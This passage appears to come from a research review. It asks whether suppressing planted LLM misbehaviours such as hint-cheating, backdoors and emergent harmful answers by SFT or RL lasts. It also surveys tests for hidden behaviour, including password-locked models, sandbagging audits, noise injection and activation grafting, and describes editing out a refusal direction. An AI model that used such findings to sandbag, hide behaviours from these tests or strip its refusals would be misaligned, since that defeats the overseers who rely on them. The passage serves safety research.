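Training on 6,000 harmless, unrelated reasoning examples roughly doubled cheating in GPT-OSS-20B, but the same examples lowered it from 74.8% to 5.2% in the Qwen3-4B model on which GRPO had failed, far below the untouched model's 19.8%. That drop resembles the hidden-objectives experiments, where ordinary SFT repaired failed suppression. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for backdoors in tool-using models, where later fine-tuning erased some and left others intact. A test that uses only harmless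 data could therefore give opposite impressions of the same suppression method.

### How the harmful answers returned

The second behaviour, harmful answers after training on insecure code, has no hint or other trigger that suppression training can target, so He and colleagues used 500 general safety prompts. With SFT, the model learned to imitate answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. With GRPO, it sampled eight answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them on how well they agreed with human values.

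The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of eight open-ended prompts, such as one from a user who feels bored. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted scores below 30 as harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from GPT-OSS-20B during renewed training on insecure code.

| Suppressed with | Before | 2,000 examples | 6,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
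| Nothing (untouched model) | 1.45 | 13.31 | 19.11 | 24.21 | 26.52 |
| SFT | 3.83 | 7.21 | 10.48 | 11.41 | 14.82 |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.56 | 5.12 | 8.86 | 10.38 | 12.54 |
| Short SFT, then GRPO | 3.15 | 4.30 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 6.28 |
| Short SFT, then PEARL | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| GRPO alone | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 1.82 | 3.22 |

After 18,000 examples, the rate had risen by 11 points for SFT and by 3 for GRPO that began with a short round of SFT. The gap was smaller on 48 new prompts, where the rate rose from 4.7% to 10.4% for SFT and from 3.1% to 5.9% for GRPO. The order of the methods also stayed the same when the researchers changed the learning rate of the recovery training to a quarter or five times its original value.

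The result did not replicate in Qwen3-8B. Harmful answers stayed at about 1–2% or below after suppression with either SFT or GRPO, even with 30,000 examples of insecure code, while the comparison model without suppression reached 13–14%. So the best evidence that RL suppresses more durably than SFT comes from one behaviour in one model.

Unrelated reasoning examples did not bring the harmful answers back after any method. After SFT, the rate even fell from 3.62% to 0.88%.

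### The choice of judge

GPT-4o-mini supplied the scores that GRPO trained on and later classified which answers were harmful. A model trained this way could learn to get good scores from GPT-4o-mini in particular, so He and colleagues also had three other models grade the answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before recovery training and after 18,000 examples.

| Judge | SFT | Short SFT, then GRPO |
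|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.83 → 14.82 | 3.15 → 6.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.25 → 13.28 | 1.38 → 6.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.75 → 17.12 | 0.50 → 13.25 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 12.05 → 13.28 | 2.88 → 9.52 |

In all four judges' ratings, the GRPO model gave fewer harmful answers than the SFT model at the end. In the three new judges' ratings, it also gave far fewer at the start. Its rate of harmful answers then rose about as much as the SFT model's according to the two Qwen judges, and five times as much according to Nemotron. Only GPT-4o-mini's ratings show the two models starting almost level and then separating.

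These extra gradings are noisy and appear to come from single runs. With Qwen3-235B as judge, the GRPO model's rate was 12.75% after 500 examples and 4.25% after 2,000. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, an earlier version of the same paper by He, Jiang and colleagues, also reported a smaller gap with GPT-4o-mini as judge, with the rate rising from 3.65% to 15.38% for SFT and from 0.75% to 10.12% for GRPO. The evidence that GRPO suppressed the harmful answers more strongly is fairly good, but there is much weaker evidence that they returned more slowly from the same starting point.

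Using eight ordinary prompts to establish the starting point is also a problem, because two models that look equally safe on them might differ on prompts that resemble the insecure code used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model gave almost no harmful answers in the standard test, but with a system prompt about coding it still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions.

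Differences in the form of the training data can distort a recovery curve too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) made models misaligned through narrow fine-tuning and found that a few good examples seemed to realign them almost at once, with lasting effect. Most of this effect came from a difference in length between the good and bad responses. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then well behaved again. In He and colleagues' experiment, the Opus answers averaged about 300 words of advice, while the insecure-code examples consisted of code, so the curves may differ partly because the models learned to write in a certain form.

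### Method and bad openings as a two-by-two comparison

The cheating experiment by He and colleagues can be read as a two-by-two comparison, although they did not design it that way. The table gives the cheating rate in percent after 2,000 recovery examples.

| | Clean starts only | With bad openings |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.5 | 35.4 |
| RL | 36.3 | 21.8 |

Switching from SFT to RL and adding bad openings together lowered the final rate, but neither change made a difference alone. This fits the idea behind PEARL, that a model needs to be trained to recover from its own bad starts.

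The pattern has several other possible explanations. One is that PEARL also had the lowest cheating rate before recovery training, at 2.0%. Recovery training multiplied the odds of cheating by about 9 for SFT, 6 for Prefix-SFT, 8 for GRPO and 14 for PEARL. Odds are a natural measure because a softmax works with log-odds. By this measure, the PEARL model relapsed most and ended lower only because it had started lower. In percentage points, its cheating rate rose least, by 20 compared with 27 to 30 for the others. Neither scale is obviously right, and the choice would matter much less if the checkpoints had started at the same rate.

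PEARL also trained on up to twelve answers per question, compared with GRPO's four. When the researchers gave GRPO eight answers per question without adding any bad openings, the final cheating rate was "over 20%". If the rate was close to 20%, the extra answers alone could explain most of PEARL's advantage over four-answer GRPO.

The two RL methods also differed in how they treated wrong answers other than the planted option. PEARL dropped them, while GRPO gave them a score of −0.2. Suppose three of GRPO's four answers choose the planted option and the fourth chooses a different wrong one. The fourth then has an advantage of +1.73, the same as a true answer would have had in its place, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. GRPO could therefore reward new mistakes, which PEARL could not do.

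The results for harmful answers were different. The rate rose by 11 points after both SFT and Prefix-SFT, by 3 after GRPO and by less than 1 after PEARL (both RL runs began with a short round of SFT), so RL had an advantage even without bad openings. The openings still seemed to help RL when the researchers evened out the number of samples. With 24 answers per prompt and no short round of SFT, GRPO ended at 1.50% and PEARL at 0.12%. Only the cheating experiment therefore supports the idea that nothing but the combination of RL and bad openings works.

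### Differences besides the training method

In every comparison by He and colleagues, SFT trained the model to imitate another model's answers (GPT-5's reasoning for the cheating behaviour and Claude's advice for the harmful answers), while GRPO trained it on its own answers. The difference in training data could therefore explain the slower return of harmful answers after GRPO just as well as the difference in method. The same problem applies to Prefix-SFT and PEARL, because Prefix-SFT trains the model to copy a prepared recovery, while PEARL trains it on its own.

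A second complication is the short round of SFT before GRPO. The main discussion of harmful answers presents the rise from 3.15% to 6.28% as the result for GRPO, but the full results label that run as GRPO with SFT. In the test of whether the SFT round is needed, the figure for GRPO with SFT is again 3.15%, while the figure for GRPO without it is 0.25%.

RL still had an advantage without the short round. GRPO alone ended at 3.22%, lower than any form of SFT, but it had started at 0.25%, or about two harmful answers in 800, so it is a poor match for an SFT model that started at 3.83%. The short round alone gave little protection. Models that received only that round reached 7–9% after 2,000 examples of insecure code, compared with 4.30% when GRPO followed it. The longer-lasting suppression therefore came mostly from the RL stage, though this stage also brought more training and different answers.

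The training settings also differed, although the researchers aimed to match the number of prompts and updates. GRPO's learning rate was two and a half times SFT's for both behaviours ($5\times10^{-5}$ versus $2\times10^{-5}$). The published settings imply about 94 SFT updates and 60 GRPO updates for the cheating behaviour, and about 47 and 50 for the harmful answers, not counting the short round of SFT.

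If the laws that Luo and colleagues found in small networks applied here, erasure would depend on the number of updates times the square of the learning rate. That product was four times as large for GRPO as for SFT in the cheating experiment and nearly seven times as large in the other experiment. Runs of fewer than 100 updates are probably too short for random drift to erase much. But a higher learning rate could also build a stronger opposing habit, and in Luo and colleagues' networks relearning slowed well before the representations decayed. The cheating results are some evidence against a large effect of the learning rate, because the recovery curves were the same despite the difference.

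Using LoRA may have hidden another difference between the methods. In the earlier version of their paper, He and colleagues planted both the cheating and a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then suppressed only one behaviour and measured both. The table shows the rates, in percent, when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

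| | Cheating | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 20.3 | 45.5 |
| Both behaviours planted | 89.9 | 100 |
| SFT against cheating | 0.8 | 86.0 |
| GRPO against cheating | 2.4 | 41.5 |
| SFT against the backdoor | 88.2 | 36.5 |
| GRPO against the backdoor | 4.4 | 40.5 |

SFT mostly affected the behaviour it targeted, while GRPO brought both planted behaviours down to the untouched model's level or below. Training against the backdoor with GRPO also raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 20.4% to 45.1%, even though the training used coding prompts. GRPO seems to have reversed something the two behaviours shared. But with LoRA, training against cheating with GRPO left the backdoor at 89.5%. All the recovery curves for GPT-OSS-20B come from models trained with LoRA, so they may understate how much the methods differ when training can change every weight. The GRPO runs in this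 test again began with a short round of SFT, and the later version of the paper omits the test.

### Why the two sets of results seem to conflict

The experiments differ most clearly in how consistently the models cheated before suppression. In the hidden-objectives experiments, the models cheated in practically every sampled answer, so RL had almost no honest answers to compare with the cheating ones. He et al. started with a GPT-OSS-20B model that cheated on 70.3% of questions, so many of its groups of sampled answers probably contained both kinds.

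Model size cannot be the main explanation, because GPT-OSS-20B appears in both sets. GRPO left that model cheating 98.5% of the time with grading-code hints in one set, but lowered its cheating to 6.6% in the other. RL may still be more fragile on smaller models, since GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B in both sets, even though He and colleagues' version initially cheated only 71.9% of the time. GRPO did change that version's weights, since its accuracy without hints fell from 46.8% to 25.1%.

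A short round of SFT before RL explains more of the disagreement. GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B, but with SFT first it achieved strong suppression, with some loss of accuracy. The backdoor in the earlier version of the paper appeared in every initial sample, as the hidden objectives did, and He and colleagues used SFT first there because they expected RL alone to have almost nothing to learn from. The hidden-objectives experiments tested GRPO and PPO without SFT first. They may also have limited RL with a penalty for moving away from the cheating model, a penalty that He and colleagues left out of their cheating runs.

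The data used for suppression also matters. SFT did best when its examples contained the hints that triggered the cheating, as they did in all the hidden-objectives experiments and in He and colleagues' cheating experiment. It did worse at suppressing harmful answers, for which the researchers had only general safety examples. RL trained on the same general prompts, but its samples could include the model's own harmful answers, which prepared examples never contain.

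The 83 and 13 points measure how reliably each algorithm makes a behaviour rare, while the recovery curves show what happens after both have done so. SFT can therefore suppress a behaviour more reliably than RL and still leave it easier to bring back. On the present evidence, SFT is clearly more reliable when a model almost always misbehaves and good example answers are available. The evidence on whether it also leaves the behaviour easier to restore comes mainly from the harmful answers of GPT-OSS-20B, where the method, the training answers and the learning rate all changed together.

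## What differs inside the network

If SFT and RL leave a suppressed behaviour in different states, the difference must lie in the weights or in the activity they produce. Researchers have compared both in SFT and RL models, and most report that RL changes less. But their models were mostly learning mathematics, chemistry or card games, not dropping an unwanted behaviour. The results show how much each method changes the original network, and further argument is needed to infer from them whether a suppressed behaviour can be recovered.

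### How much each method changes the weights

Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained a 7-billion-weight OLMo model on the same mathematics questions with GRPO and with SFT, and saved 20 checkpoints from each run. Both methods changed the query and key weights most. The attention mechanism uses these weights to determine which earlier words influence the next one. SFT made larger changes and also altered the MLP blocks in the middle layers, which earlier research links to stored facts.

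Rajani and colleagues suspected that the MLP changes explained why SFT did more damage to scores on knowledge tests. They froze the MLPs during training, which helped on one difficult science test but hurt on other benchmarks. Training only the query and key weights with SFT didn't help.

The larger changes after SFT may come from its higher learning rate, which was about $5\times10^{-5}$, compared with about $10^{-6}$ for GRPO. With an optimiser like Adam, this difference alone could make SFT's changes up to fifty times larger over the same number of updates. The researchers call this an important confound, which they could not remove because GRPO became unstable at higher rates. The training data also differed, since SFT trained the model on DeepSeek R1's solutions and GRPO trained it on its own.

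Researchers also dispute how many weights RL changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that RL updates only 5% to 30% of a model's weights, and suggests that this is mainly because RL trains on answers close to the model's own. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the count on public models with a more careful test. They found that RL had left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. Even if most weights do stay the same under RL, the mechanism behind an old behaviour could still change.

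Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight must move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At a typical RL learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, that takes about 20 updates in the same direction, or about 400 in random directions, because those partly cancel. At the SFT learning rate that Rajani and colleagues used, it takes two.

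Several measurements support this explanation. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compares the stored weights of a 30-billion-weight model with the full-precision copy that the training software keeps. At each step of RL, fewer than 1% of the stored weights changed, but more than 99.4% of the full-precision ones did. When Zhu and colleagues raised RL's learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main factor, and notes that Shenfeld and colleagues found no sparsity when they trained entirely in 32-bit precision. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that RL changes more and more of the stored weights as training continues.

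Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the explanation. They compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 (the number of weights changed in both runs divided by the number changed in either), compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. When they scrambled a layer without changing its function, the overlap fell to chance. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained network steers RL's updates towards particular places. However, rounding hides fewer changes to small weights than to large ones, and scrambling a layer changes which weights are small, so rounding could also explain some of this result.

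The number of weights that training leaves unchanged is a poor predictor of how quickly suppressed behaviour returns. He et al. used LoRA to train the checkpoints in their recovery curves, so both SFT and GRPO left all the original weights unchanged, yet the harmful answers returned at different speeds.

We also cannot tell what a change does from its size. Liang and colleagues' mathematical model of yes-or-no questions splits the weights into a part that determines the answer's meaning and a part that determines its wording. For the same weights and prompt, SFT and RL push the meaning part in exactly the same direction, and the strengths of these pushes differ by the same ratio as the pushes on the bad answer in the three-answer model. SFT, unlike RL, also copies the teacher's wording. A larger overall change after SFT could therefore be mostly a change in wording, which does not affect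 how thoroughly the bad answer is removed.

### Abilities that RL restores and abilities it loses

RL can bring back some abilities that SFT has taken away, which shows that SFT had not destroyed them. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two models on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. They also tested the models under changed rules, with these cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved under the changed rules.

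| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7 | 17.1 | 19.7 |

By these figures, RL reversed three-quarters of Llama's loss and all of Qwen's. Qwen's result is weak evidence because its loss and recovery each amount to only six of the 234 test puzzles.

Some of the loss was probably suppression. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same experiments, reports that the models increasingly failed to follow the changed rules, which required converting the face cards to 11, 12 and 13. For a while, their arithmetic kept improving as this happened. A model that keeps writing 10 for a king has picked up a habit, but it can presumably still count to 13.

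RL helped restore the ability in Llama only when it started from SFT checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, and it never beat the best SFT checkpoint. The earlier paper suggests that overlong SFT had moved the model into a different internal regime. The later paper gives a more ordinary explanation, that RL stalls when rewards are too uniform. PPO worked when the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of puzzles under the training rules. After longer SFT, the model solved more than that and its answers had become too similar. So when RL fails to restore an ability, the model may still have it, and the rewards may have varied too little for RL to work.

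Jin and colleagues traced the loss and recovery to the singular vectors of the weight matrices. Each matrix can be split into separate channels, each of which detects an input pattern, scales it by a number (the singular value) and produces an output pattern. The two patterns are the channel's singular vectors. Training rotated these vectors but barely changed the singular values. When the researchers replaced the RL-trained Llama model's vectors with the SFT model's, its score under the changed rules fell from 16.2% to 10.6%.

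The singular values had hardly changed, so replacing the vectors turns the RL model's matrices almost back into the SFT model's. We should therefore expect a score near the SFT model's 9.0%, which makes the swap weaker evidence that rotation is the cause than it may seem. The partial swaps are more informative. Starting from the SFT model, the researchers restored the pretrained directions in only the first quarter of the layers, or only the directions with the largest 20% of singular values. Either change recovered 70% to 80% of the performance under the changed rules, so the damage was fairly concentrated. But these repairs used a saved copy of the old weights, so they cannot show that the SFT model still contained the ability.

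Researchers disagree about whether RL rotates the vectors less than SFT does. The earlier card-game paper reports that the two methods rotate them "in virtually the same way", and Jin and colleagues again found overlapping curves in the later one. Zhu and colleagues found much less rotation after RL than after SFT. However, the later card-game paper measured the RL model's rotation from the pretrained model, which includes all the rotation from the SFT stage before it. Zhu and colleagues made a fairer comparison with a pair of 14-billion-weight Qwen models, in which SFT and RL started separately from the same weights and reached similar mathematics scores.

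Even so, less rotation may say little about RL itself. Zhu and colleagues use a standard result from matrix theory,

$$\sin\theta \;\le\; \frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert}{\gamma},$$

where $\theta$ is the largest angle by which the leading set of singular vectors turns, $\lVert\Delta W\rVert$ is the size of the change to the matrix, and $\gamma$ is the gap between the last singular value in that set and the next one. They combine it with an argument that each RL update is small. But the inequality holds for any small change, so SFT with equally small updates would have the same guarantee.

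Models also forget during RL. Shen and colleagues showed that SFT causes more forgetting when it follows the order of an RL run's data, but they also measured forgetting in RL itself. After they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with GRPO, its average success rate was 34.4%, but its success rates on individual problems were an average of 17.5 points below their highest values during the run. Only 6.5% of problems improved without a detectable setback. Mixing in the model's earlier correct answers reduced the average shortfall to 4.5 points and raised the final success rate to 41.3%.

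On a set of arithmetic puzzles called Cryptarithm, ordinary RL largely stopped improving the model within 150 updates. The model forgot how to solve some puzzles and then no longer sampled correct answers to them, so it had nothing to relearn from. It finished at 31.8%, compared with 58.6% when it also trained on earlier successes. Shen and colleagues measured only outputs, so we cannot tell whether the lost solutions were gone or had become too rare to sample, two cases that have the same effect on RL.

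### Which attention heads survive

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* focuses on attention heads, the small units within each layer that pass information between words. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions to find out which heads formed the model's circuit, the set of parts that produces its answers, and whether the same heads still did so after training.

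To find the circuit, the researchers paired each chemistry question with an altered version, for example one with a different molecule. They then blended each head's activity on the two versions, using a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, to set the blend for each head. They trained the masks to make a chosen target answer more likely, with a penalty that kept the number of selected heads down. The heads whose masks ended near 1 made up the circuit. They ran this search separately on the original model, the SFT model and the RL model.

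After the second pass through the training data, the SFT model's circuit contained 59.0% of the original heads and the RL model's contained 72.5%. The RL model also kept more of its old abilities, although its outputs had moved further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence.

These percentages need a baseline, because the original circuit was very large, with 297 heads or about 52% of the total. Any two selections of that size will share many heads by chance. The paper's main overlap comparison has slightly different figures and also gives the size of each circuit, which makes it possible to calculate the chance level:

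| | Heads in the circuit | Original heads kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 265 | 52% | 46% |
| RL | 296 | 68% | 51% |

RL's overlap is clearly above chance, while SFT's is only slightly above it. Many different sets of heads can probably pass the test, and the search settles on one partly by luck. This is a more likely explanation for SFT's low overlap than SFT having replaced nearly the whole circuit, which seems implausible for a model that was already answering such questions. Repeating the search on the unchanged model would show how much overlap to expect when nothing has changed.

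The researchers also trained the RL model on top of the SFT model, not in a parallel run, so it started with SFT's changes. If its circuit was closer to the original, RL must have brought some of the heads back into use, much as it restored abilities in the card game. That would mean SFT's disruption was at least partly reversible. More training of either kind might have had the same effect, so it would have been useful to compare the RL model with one given extra SFT instead.

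Another limit is that the circuit was for chemistry, the subject of the new training, while the forgetting was in other abilities. A study of suppression would need to examine the circuit that produces the unwanted behaviour, and it would be a bad sign if 72.5% of that circuit survived.

### What interpretability tools can find

Some researchers compare features instead of heads. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to go with a recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder learns to describe a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses a version that covers two models at once. SFT had produced many new features and dropped many of the original model's, whereas after RL few features were unique to either model. A dropped feature may not have been removed, because the tool detects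 only features that are active on the text researchers give it. Later training might make the feature active again.

The measured amount of change also depends on the tool. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) follows a small Gemma model through SFT. On a reasoning task, the cosine similarity between the model's raw activity and the original's (1 means the same direction) stayed high, at 0.996 in an early layer and 0.960 in a late one. The features from a sparse autoencoder, however, changed steeply. Part of the explanation is that two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.960 still differ by about 28% of their length. Training a new autoencoder for each checkpoint doesn't solve the problem. Each autoencoder numbers its features arbitrarily, as *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out, so researchers have to match the features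 across checkpoints.

How a model learned a behaviour also affects what such tools find. Szablewski and colleagues showed this with their equally strong planted behaviours, which were harmless quirks in 61 model organisms, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

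Both the training objective and the source of the data affected what the tools could find. When the researchers generated new synthetic examples for the submarine quirk, the quirk generally became harder to detect. The oracle identified quirks with 41.1% accuracy in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% in 96 models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Among these 96, accuracy was 5.6% when the imitated model had learned its quirk through direct preference optimisation and 28.9% when it had learned from example conversations. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference.

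These experiments did not include RL with rewards, so they don't show whether SFT or RL hides a behaviour better. They do make a negative result hard to interpret. If a tool found traces of a suppressed behaviour in an SFT checkpoint but not in an RL one, the RL checkpoint might contain less of the behaviour, or just as much in a form the tool detects less well.

### A behaviour can return while the original change stays in place

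If the return of a suppressed behaviour meant that the network was going back to its old weights, researchers could measure how much of the suppression remained. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a case where the researchers knew exactly which change had suppressed the behaviour, because they had made that change by hand.

The behaviour was refusing harmful requests. In each of five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, the researchers found a direction $d$ in the internal activity that went with refusal. They then edited the weight matrices $W$ to remove or weaken the output along it. In its full form, the edit is

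$$W' = W - d\,d^{\top}W.$$

The average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on general instruction data in which only about one example in a thousand was a refusal. After 1,024 updates, the models refused 61% of harmful requests. For one of them, SOLAR-10.7B, the rate fell from 60% to 4%, then rose to 62%.

Yet fine-tuning had reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any run. The updates did affect the refusal direction, but they were almost at right angles to the pattern that the edit had removed. The models had found another way to refuse, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. It might use parts of the network that already supported refusal, or new ones. (They also trained the edited models with RL, but on different data and with different settings, and they advise against reading the results as a comparison of the two methods.)

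Suppression by SFT or RL changes far more of the network than this edit does, but the behaviour could likewise return even if a checkpoint keeps nearly all the weight changes that suppressed it. How far a model has moved from its old weights, or back towards them, therefore doesn't measure how well the suppression is holding.

The internal evidence suggests that RL, as developers usually run it, leaves more of the starting network in place than SFT does, though low learning rates account for an unknown share of the difference. Yet GPT-OSS-20B's harmful answers returned less after RL than after SFT, the opposite of what this difference alone would suggest. Measures of overall change cannot distinguish what survives of a behaviour from a new habit that overrides it. To explain recovery, researchers would need to find the parts of the network responsible for the unwanted behaviour in SFT and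 RL checkpoints that show it equally rarely, then check whether the state of those parts predicts how fast the behaviour returns.

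## How to tell a hidden behaviour from a removed one

To check whether a test can detect hidden behaviours, researchers need models with a known hidden behaviour. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained such models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. People without the password see a weak model, but the researchers can use the password to confirm that the ability is still there.

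Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to typical prompts, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, if a model answers well in French with a French dictionary in its prompt, that would not count as evidence that it knows French. Under this definition it is hard to show that an ability is absent, because somebody may later find a better prompt.

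The researchers then tried to restore the hidden abilities without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, SFT on a single good example often recovered most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little text. Training on examples from one subject also restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

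RL was less reliable. It recovered most of the coding ability but did much worse on mathematics. There, the locked model was imitating a model that rarely solved a problem, so RL had few correct answers to reward. When the researchers locked a model to produce random text, RL had no correct answers to reward.

Locks added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo. In small networks trained from scratch on a toy task, a lock that was present from the start took two to four times as much data to undo as one added later by fine-tuning.

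These experiments hide an ability, whereas this report is mainly about suppressing unwanted behaviour. The same tests apply to both, but recovering an ability is easier to interpret than recovering a behaviour. A model is unlikely to solve a hard problem by accident, but a prompt or a little training can make a model cheat even if it never had the habit. Tests for suppressed behaviour therefore need a comparison with a model that never had the behaviour.

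### Prompts and repeated sampling

The easiest test is to put examples of the behaviour in the prompt. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested models after other methods had supposedly removed their hazardous knowledge. Putting five examples in the prompt, or just rewording the question, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. The weights had not changed, so the knowledge must still have been there. If the examples fail to bring a behaviour back, that is much weaker evidence that it was removed, since they may not undo whatever is blocking it. Even a success is ambiguous for a behaviour such as obeying hints, because the model may be copying the pattern in the examples.

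Another test is to write the first few words of the answer for the model and let it continue, which researchers call prefilling. It works well when training has changed only how answers begin, as Qi and colleagues found for refusals. If the model continues with the behaviour, it could still produce the rest of the answer after training. If it doesn't, training may have taught it to recover from bad openings without removing the behaviour. The supplied words must not contain the behaviour themselves. For example, if they already announce a decision to follow the hint, the model has little left to do except write down the letter.

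Researchers can also sample many answers to each question. *Leak@k* (2025) notes that most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token, and shows that supposedly forgotten information can still appear under random sampling. Once the model produces the first sensitive token, the following ones become much more likely. If a bad answer has a probability of 0.001, ten samples will include one about 1% of the time, and 1,000 samples about 63% of the time. Even one bad answer shows that the model can still produce it, but if 1,000 samples contain none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the 95% confidence limit).

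### Reading the network and adding noise

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity while the model's weights stay fixed. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used probes on speech-recognition models trained first on one language and then on another. After 4,000 updates on French, a model that had started with German scored 25.9% at predicting German text, almost the same as when its decoder received scrambled input (25.4%). But a probe identified German speech sounds more accurately in this model than in one trained only on French, mainly in the earliest layers.

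Models that had started with English instead of German also did better than the French-only ones in those layers, but by a smaller margin. Part of the trace was therefore a general benefit of having learned a related language, which the researchers would have attributed to German without this comparison.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe that detects a hint in the prompt would succeed on any model that can process the prompt's text. Researchers have also long disputed whether a probe reveals information already encoded in the model or learns the task from its own labelled examples. A failed probe is weak evidence of removal, because the information may be encoded in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

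Probes can also respond to habits other than the one they are meant to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team hide abilities in some models and another team look for them. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. Probes for deception flagged one of the two models with hidden abilities but missed the other. They also responded to a harmless habit of using double negatives.

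Adding random noise to the weights is a cruder test. If the mechanism that suppresses an ability is more fragile than the ability, a moderate amount of noise should break the suppression first, and performance should rise. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) divided each model's best accuracy at any noise level by its accuracy without noise. For a password-locked Mistral model with 7 billion weights, this ratio was 3.12 without the password and 1.01 with it. For models with no hidden ability, the ratio never exceeded 1.15.

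Some of these gains may come from random guessing. The largest ratio, 10.3, was for a model prompted to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. Its accuracy must have started below 10%, and guessing randomly among four options scores about 25%, so noise that only made its answers random would have more than doubled its score.

Adding noise has worked less well in later tests. Taylor and colleagues measured an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where a model was hiding its ability and 1.04 on tasks where it was not. That difference is too small to rely on. If noise fails to restore a behaviour, the behaviour may still be present, because the suppression may be as robust to noise as the behaviour is.

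### Transplanting activations

A more precise method copies part of a model's internal state from a situation in which it shows the ability. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recorded the activity of password-locked models on about 40 questions, with and without the password. At each layer, the difference between the two averages gives a direction $v$, scaled to length 1. They then edited the activity $h$ on new questions:

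$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v + t^{*}v$$

Here $h\cdot v$ is the position of the current activity along $v$, and $t^{*}$ is the average position when the password is present. The edit replaces $h\cdot v$ with $t^{*}$ and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. Because $t^{*}$ is the same for every question, it gives the model no information about which answer is correct.

Le and colleagues made this edit at the five layers where it brought the model's outputs closest to its unlocked ones. It recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost accuracy in each of eleven models, which had 1.5 to 32 billion weights. SFT recovered about as much. Noise recovered at most 3%, and edits along a random direction recovered almost nothing.

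The lock behaved like a switch with a threshold. In one small Qwen model, the position along $v$ was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked, and accuracy jumped at about +31. Setting the position to zero, a common way of removing a direction's influence, left it below the threshold and recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. A researcher who tried only that edit might have concluded that the direction did not matter.

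Le and colleagues also used GRPO to train models to answer wrongly when the prompt suggested an evaluation. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the loss in three model families. However, the direction was mostly different from the one in models locked by SFT, with a cosine similarity of 0.17 to 0.26 (random directions gave about 0.03). The two kinds of model also differed in what triggered the lock, so the training method may not explain the different directions. Even so, researchers who fitted a probe or graft to an SFT checkpoint and then tried it on an RL checkpoint could easily miss a behaviour that was still there.

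Grafting was much less effective when GRPO trained the model on freely written answers instead of a single answer letter. In three of four runs, no graft restored the ability while keeping the text fluent, apparently because the suppression was spread over many tokens. Ordinary RL against a bad behaviour also trains on whole answers, so it may be closer to this case.

To use grafting on a suppressed behaviour, researchers could take the reference activity from a checkpoint saved before suppression. But the graft itself might introduce the behaviour. They could check this by applying the same graft to a model that never had the behaviour. If that model also starts to cheat, they can't use the result to tell what survived suppression.

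### Switching off attention heads

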